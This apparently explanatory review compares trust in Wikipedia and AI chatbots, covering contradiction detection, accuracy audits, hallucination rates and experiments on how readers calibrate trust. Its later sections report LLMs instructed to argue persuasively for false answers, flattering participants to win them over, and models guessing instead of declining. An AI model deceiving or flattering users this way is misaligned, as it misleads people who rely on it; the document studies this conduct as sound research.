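Semnani and colleagues also report that history articles had the highest rate of inconsistency, at 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for mathematics. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, which is lower than both. With only 23 confirmed cases, any breakdown by subject would also be very rough.

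These contradictions can also reach chatbot users. Semnani and colleagues examined a standard set of questions that are each supposed to have a single answer according to Wikipedia, and found that 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A chatbot that searches Wikipedia could therefore answer such a question differently depending on which article it finds.

Ordinary readers probably notice very few contradictions, since they aren't looking for them and usually read one article at a time. Even experienced editors struggle to find them. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced editors articles known to contain several inconsistencies, with half an hour for each article. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE's help than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose.

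The studies by Semnani, Kim, Lee, Swoopes and their colleagues do not show whether a reader who finds two conflicting Wikipedia articles loses confidence in one article, in both or in the whole site. Semnani and colleagues tested editors and did not measure trust, while the others tested AI answers. None of them covers conflicts between language editions, which Semnani and colleagues left for future work.

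The chatbot results may not apply to encyclopedias. Someone who gets two different answers from ChatGPT has only one source to blame, and several of Lee and colleagues' participants thought the AI was confused. Readers of two conflicting articles can attribute the difference to different editors or an outdated page. They may trust Wikipedia as much as before and look for a better reference. But people who expect an encyclopedia to have been checked might be more disappointed by a contradiction than people who expect a chatbot to make mistakes.

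Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions in chatbot replies, and CLAIRE, a browser extension, already does something similar for Wikipedia. But 21 of the 44 facts it flagged in the random sample were not confirmed as contradictions. An editor can check each flag before changing anything, but a reader who trusts the highlighting would doubt facts with no confirmed contradiction almost as often as contradictory ones.

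## Whether trust follows accuracy

A reader who starts to doubt a source after catching one mistake may be right to do so, or may be rejecting a source that is nearly always correct. *Calibration* is the match between how much people trust a source and how often it is right. Judging it requires knowing how accurate encyclopedias and chatbots are, and whether people's trust comes closer to matching that accuracy as they use them.

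### Wikipedia's errors

In the best-known test, published in December 2005, the journal *Nature* asked reviewers to compare 42 science entries in Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Nature* concluded that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Britannica replied that, by the same numbers, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also complained that *Nature* had used excerpts of some articles and counted differences of editorial opinion as errors, but *Nature* stood by its study.

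Wikipedia's editors have had 21 years to rewrite those entries. Sverrir Steinsson concluded in 2023 that the site had gone from a dubious source to an increasingly reliable one, as editors who favoured fringe views left and those who stayed began to label pseudoscience and conspiracy theories more plainly.

Studies of Wikipedia's accuracy on single subjects have given very different results. A comparison of nine history entries, published in *Reference Services Review* in 2008, found that Wikipedia was 80% accurate and other reference works were 95% to 96% accurate. A 2014 study in *PLOS ONE* found that Wikipedia's drug information was 99.7% accurate when compared with a pharmacology textbook, and 83.8% complete.

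An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that same year examined Wikipedia's pages on 22 drugs that had received new safety warnings. Editors added the warning within two weeks on 41% of the pages, but 36% still lacked it more than a year later. Both drug results can be true, since a page can be accurate in what it states and still leave out a new danger.

Most of these checks are over a decade old, and none covers Wikipedia as a whole. Its quality also varies a lot between heavily edited articles and short ones that few people read.

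### Chatbots' errors

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on many subjects. What the firm calls the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In simplified form:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

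Rates differ widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

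This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, got more of the questions right. But when Astra didn't know an answer, it usually guessed. Two invented models show why this matters to someone deciding whether to believe a reply:

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of the answers it gives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60%, guesses on 59% of the rest | 60% | 24% | 16% | 72% |
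| Knows 50%, guesses on 4% of the rest | 50% | 2% | 48% | 96% |

The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second is much more likely to be right when it does answer. No single level of trust suits both, yet most polls ask people whether they trust "AI". The rates are also a poor guide to chatbots that search the web, which can look up some of the facts the model lacks.

Questions about the news are harder than questions about settled facts. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

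The 45% figure made the headlines, but it includes faults such as missing context and mixing opinion with fact. The 20% figure is closer to what most people mean by inaccuracy. The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they were judging products that compete with them for readers. The EBU (2025) noted some improvement since a BBC study earlier that year, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

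The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated its audit, but others have done similar work. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. Most of the errors were outdated figures given as current, or rules from one part of the UK described as if they applied everywhere.

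Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports more favourable results from a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can also mislead even when all its facts are right. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that some replies subtly legitimised conspiracy theories through poor judgement about context.

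### Why the figures don't make a ranking

It is tempting to put these results in one list and see who wins. The trouble is that the assessors counted different things:

| What they tested | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia science entries, 2005 | Errors and omissions per article | About 4 |
| Wikipedia drug information, 2014 | Agreement with a textbook | 99.7% |
| AI models, October and November 2026 | Wrong guesses among questions not answered correctly | 4% to 59% |
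| AI answers about the news, 2025 | Answers with major factual errors | 20% |

Length alone can make equally accurate sources look completely different. Suppose that 4% of statements are wrong in both a 100-statement article and a chatbot's five-statement reply, and that errors occur independently. The share of texts with at least one error is then

$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 98\% \quad \text{for the articles}$$

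$$1 - 0.96^{5} \approx 18\% \quad \text{for the replies}$$

A reader who takes a single fact from either the AI answer or the encyclopedia has the same 4% chance of getting a wrong one, although someone who compared these two figures would think the encyclopedia far worse.

The choice of questions matters just as much. Test designers look for questions that models find difficult, whereas *Nature* picked ordinary science topics. Answers to questions about the news also change by the hour, unlike answers found in a pharmacology textbook.

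A fair comparison gives both sources the same topics and judges. Skarlinski and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. They used PaperQA2, an LLM system that searches scientific papers and writes from what it finds, to write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Experts checked individual statements and found that PaperQA2's were more accurate on average than those in the existing Wikipedia articles.

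The result is impressive, but the topic suited the system. PaperQA2 had plenty of papers on genes to search, and Wikipedia's articles on them probably have few readers who could correct a mistake. The experts also judged statements against their cited sources, which is not quite the same as judging whether they were true. PaperQA2 is also a specialised research tool, while Grokipedia, a much larger attempt at an LLM encyclopedia with references, has had embarrassing errors.

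### How sure people are of a single answer

An LLM assigns a probability to the answer it gives, which is a kind of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after they read the model's explanation.

People generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. People were also worse than the model's own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps shrank.

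So the models had some useful information about which answers to doubt, but their normal wording didn't convey it. This may partly explain why participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, could barely tell right replies from wrong ones. But it only concerns people seeing an answer for the first time. People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how far to trust it.

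### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether trust follows accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered those five again.

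In most conditions the adviser was an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, even if it was false. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant accepted its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 others got no such feedback. Participants had felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser was right about it for roughly half of them.

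A simple formula gives an idea of what a sensible person might learn from four answers. Suppose people start out as if they had already seen the adviser give *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. After *n* more answers, *r* of them right, they estimate its accuracy as

$$\frac{a + r}{a + b + n}$$

With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, they initially expect the adviser to be right 90% of the time. The table compares the formula with the share of participants who deferred to the adviser on the fifth question.

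| Adviser's first four answers | Formula, with feedback | Gave way, with feedback | Formula, no feedback | Gave way, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 93% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Half right | 79% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| All wrong | 64% | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The close match is weak evidence for the formula, because the starting values were made up to fit and the share of people who follow an adviser isn't the same as how accurate each person thinks it is. Still, the formula helps explain the results. Four errors aren't enough to destroy trust that starts high, and people have little reason to change their minds if nobody tells them about the errors.

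Starting with high trust isn't foolish, either. The model could answer these questions correctly when asked to, and it gave false answers only because it was instructed to.

Participants' behaviour did not match their opinions of the adviser. Those who had learned that it was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it on the fifth question. In the experiment without feedback, people sensed that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes than the others, but they deferred to all three about equally.

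### When a good record misleads

According to the paper's abstract, people learned to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, by 67% to 21%, but only with feedback. Without it, the figures were 38% for helpful models and 48% for unhelpful ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.351). These figures come from the third experiment, with 420 undergraduates.

These numbers measure how often people followed bad advice. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues chose the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Advisers with a perfect record until then talked 67% of people out of a correct answer.

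Feedback seems to have made people less likely to follow wrong advice from the adviser that had been wrong before (21% did, against 48% without feedback), but more likely to follow it from the reliable adviser (67% against 38%). This is a drawback of calibration itself, because people who trust a source for usually being right will also tend to believe its rare mistakes.

Some participants in this experiment saw just one line naming the supposedly correct answer. Of these, 17% accepted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This doesn't show that static text is safer in general, since the line, unlike an encyclopedia article, gave no reasons.

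In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. After exclusions, the participants were 386 American adults recruited online.

| Adviser | Gave way when the record was all right | Gave way when the record was half right |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A good record helped the LLM a great deal but made no significant difference for the human advisers. These were ordinary participants arguing for whatever answer the researchers gave them. Even when that answer was right, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Advisers gain little trust from a correct answer if their reasons for it are false. A Wikipedia editor with a source would presumably do better, so the result doesn't show that people prefer chatbots to encyclopedias.

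Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is well supported, as 83% of participants who disagreed with the LLM on their very first question switched to its answer. The evidence that trust isn't gained is weaker. When the researchers compared questions on which the LLM was equally likely to be assigned a true or a false answer, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. However, they hadn't planned this comparison, and a broader version of it fell just short of statistical significance.

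### Whether the truth is easier to believe

People could avoid bad advice without feedback if true arguments were more convincing than false ones. Across the four experiments, on questions where the adviser's record couldn't affect the comparison, the LLM persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimated that the truth's advantage was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their first answer, but only about 1 point among those who were 50% sure. Someone looking up a fact is usually in the second group. Confidence also wasn't much of a guide to who was right, because 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

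The LLM's way of arguing was also a poor guide to accuracy. When defending a falsehood, it used mathematics less often and was more likely to begin by acknowledging the other person's point. Participants could in principle have noticed these differences, but the LLM's success was associated with flattery. When its first message flattered the participant, the odds of winning them over were about 2.5 times as high, although the researchers hadn't assigned flattery at random.

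### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

The biggest difference from real life is that the researchers told the model which answer to defend. Ordinary chatbots aren't set up to persuade anyone of a falsehood, and their accidental errors may be easier or harder to notice. No popular chatbot is wrong four times out of four on questions like these. Participants also had no money at stake, and all five conversations happened in one sitting, whereas many people have used a chatbot for years.

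Some of these differences would make learning easier in everyday life, since people have more time and more at stake. But two others make it much harder, because real chatbots are wrong far less often, which gives people fewer errors to learn from, and nobody tells them the right answer afterwards.

Suppose that a chatbot gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and that a user checks a share *v* of them, picked at random. If checking always reveals an error, the chance that the user has caught none after *n* questions is

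$$(1 - ev)^n$$

A user might ask a chatbot 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of checking each answer, close to the rate at which Ding and colleagues' participants looked at citations. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the user has a 61% chance of never catching an error. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is still 37%. Many users of the less accurate chatbot will therefore never have caught an error, just like most users of the more accurate one.

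### People who have caught a chatbot out

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. Another 14% weren't sure, and one of them said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

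Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

The percentages appear to cover all the users, including those who had never noticed a hallucination, so we can't conclude that half of the people who catch a chatbot making things up don't care. Some of the people who lost trust did so during the survey, after seeing the example it gave. One wrote that the example had made them feel unsure about all the answers they had ever got from AI.

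Unchanged trust can also mean different things. After a chatbot makes a mistake, one person's trust may stay the same because they were already sceptical, and another's because they did not take the mistake seriously.

Eleven percent of participants said their trust depended on what was at stake. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but the chatbot is no more accurate when the stakes are low.

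Ryser and colleagues interpret these findings to mean that people calibrate their trust to the situation. Their survey shows that people adjust their trust, but not that they adjust it to the right level, because it didn't measure how often the respondents' chatbots were right. Self-reports like these also warrant caution, because participants in Jones and colleagues' study rated an adviser as unreliable and then did what it suggested.

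The survey counts against the idea that errors lead to general cynicism. Most participants went on using LLMs with some reservations, and few had reached the point Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU warned about, where people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all".

### Whether public corrections give readers better feedback

The feedback that Jones and colleagues gave participants had an effect because it was immediate, came from an authority and told them whether that particular piece of advice was right. Wikipedia's corrections rarely meet all three conditions. They improve the article for later readers, but people who read the error and left usually don't see the correction, so they don't learn from it how far to trust Wikipedia.

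There don't seem to be any experiments on whether public corrections improve readers' calibration, so the rest of this argument is inference.

Warning tags are probably the most useful kind of feedback for an individual, since people see them while reading. If sentences marked "citation needed" are wrong more often than others, readers who notice the tag can lower their trust in that sentence without lowering it for the rest of the article. The fixed notice under a chatbot's replies doesn't show which sentences are more likely to be wrong.

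Public corrections may also work indirectly, through Wikipedia's reputation. Everyone reads the same article, so a journalist or researcher can check it and publish the result for others to confirm, as *Nature* did. Individual readers then don't have to catch the errors themselves. Audits of chatbots serve the same purpose, but users can't look up whether anyone has checked the particular answer they received.

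Reputation can lag behind accuracy, though. In 2006, a lecturer at the University of Nottingham asked 55 academics to review Wikipedia articles, some in their own field and some chosen at random. The academics who knew the subject found the articles more credible than the others did, even though they reported mistakes, including spelling errors, in 13% of them. The study was small, but it suggests that people who couldn't check an article trusted it less than it deserved.

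Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbot users will see it. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, it got misinformation both before and after its fact-checkers had written about that material. Wikipedia can be slow too, as the drug pages without safety warnings show, but anyone who noticed a missing warning could have added it.

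What people learn about a chatbot also goes out of date when the company replaces the model. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered participants in 40% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 8%. GPT-4.5 had also sometimes abandoned a false answer it was supposed to defend, usually when the participant disagreed, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. A user who had learned to test GPT-4.5's answers by arguing with it would have found that GPT-5 held firm whether it was right or wrong.
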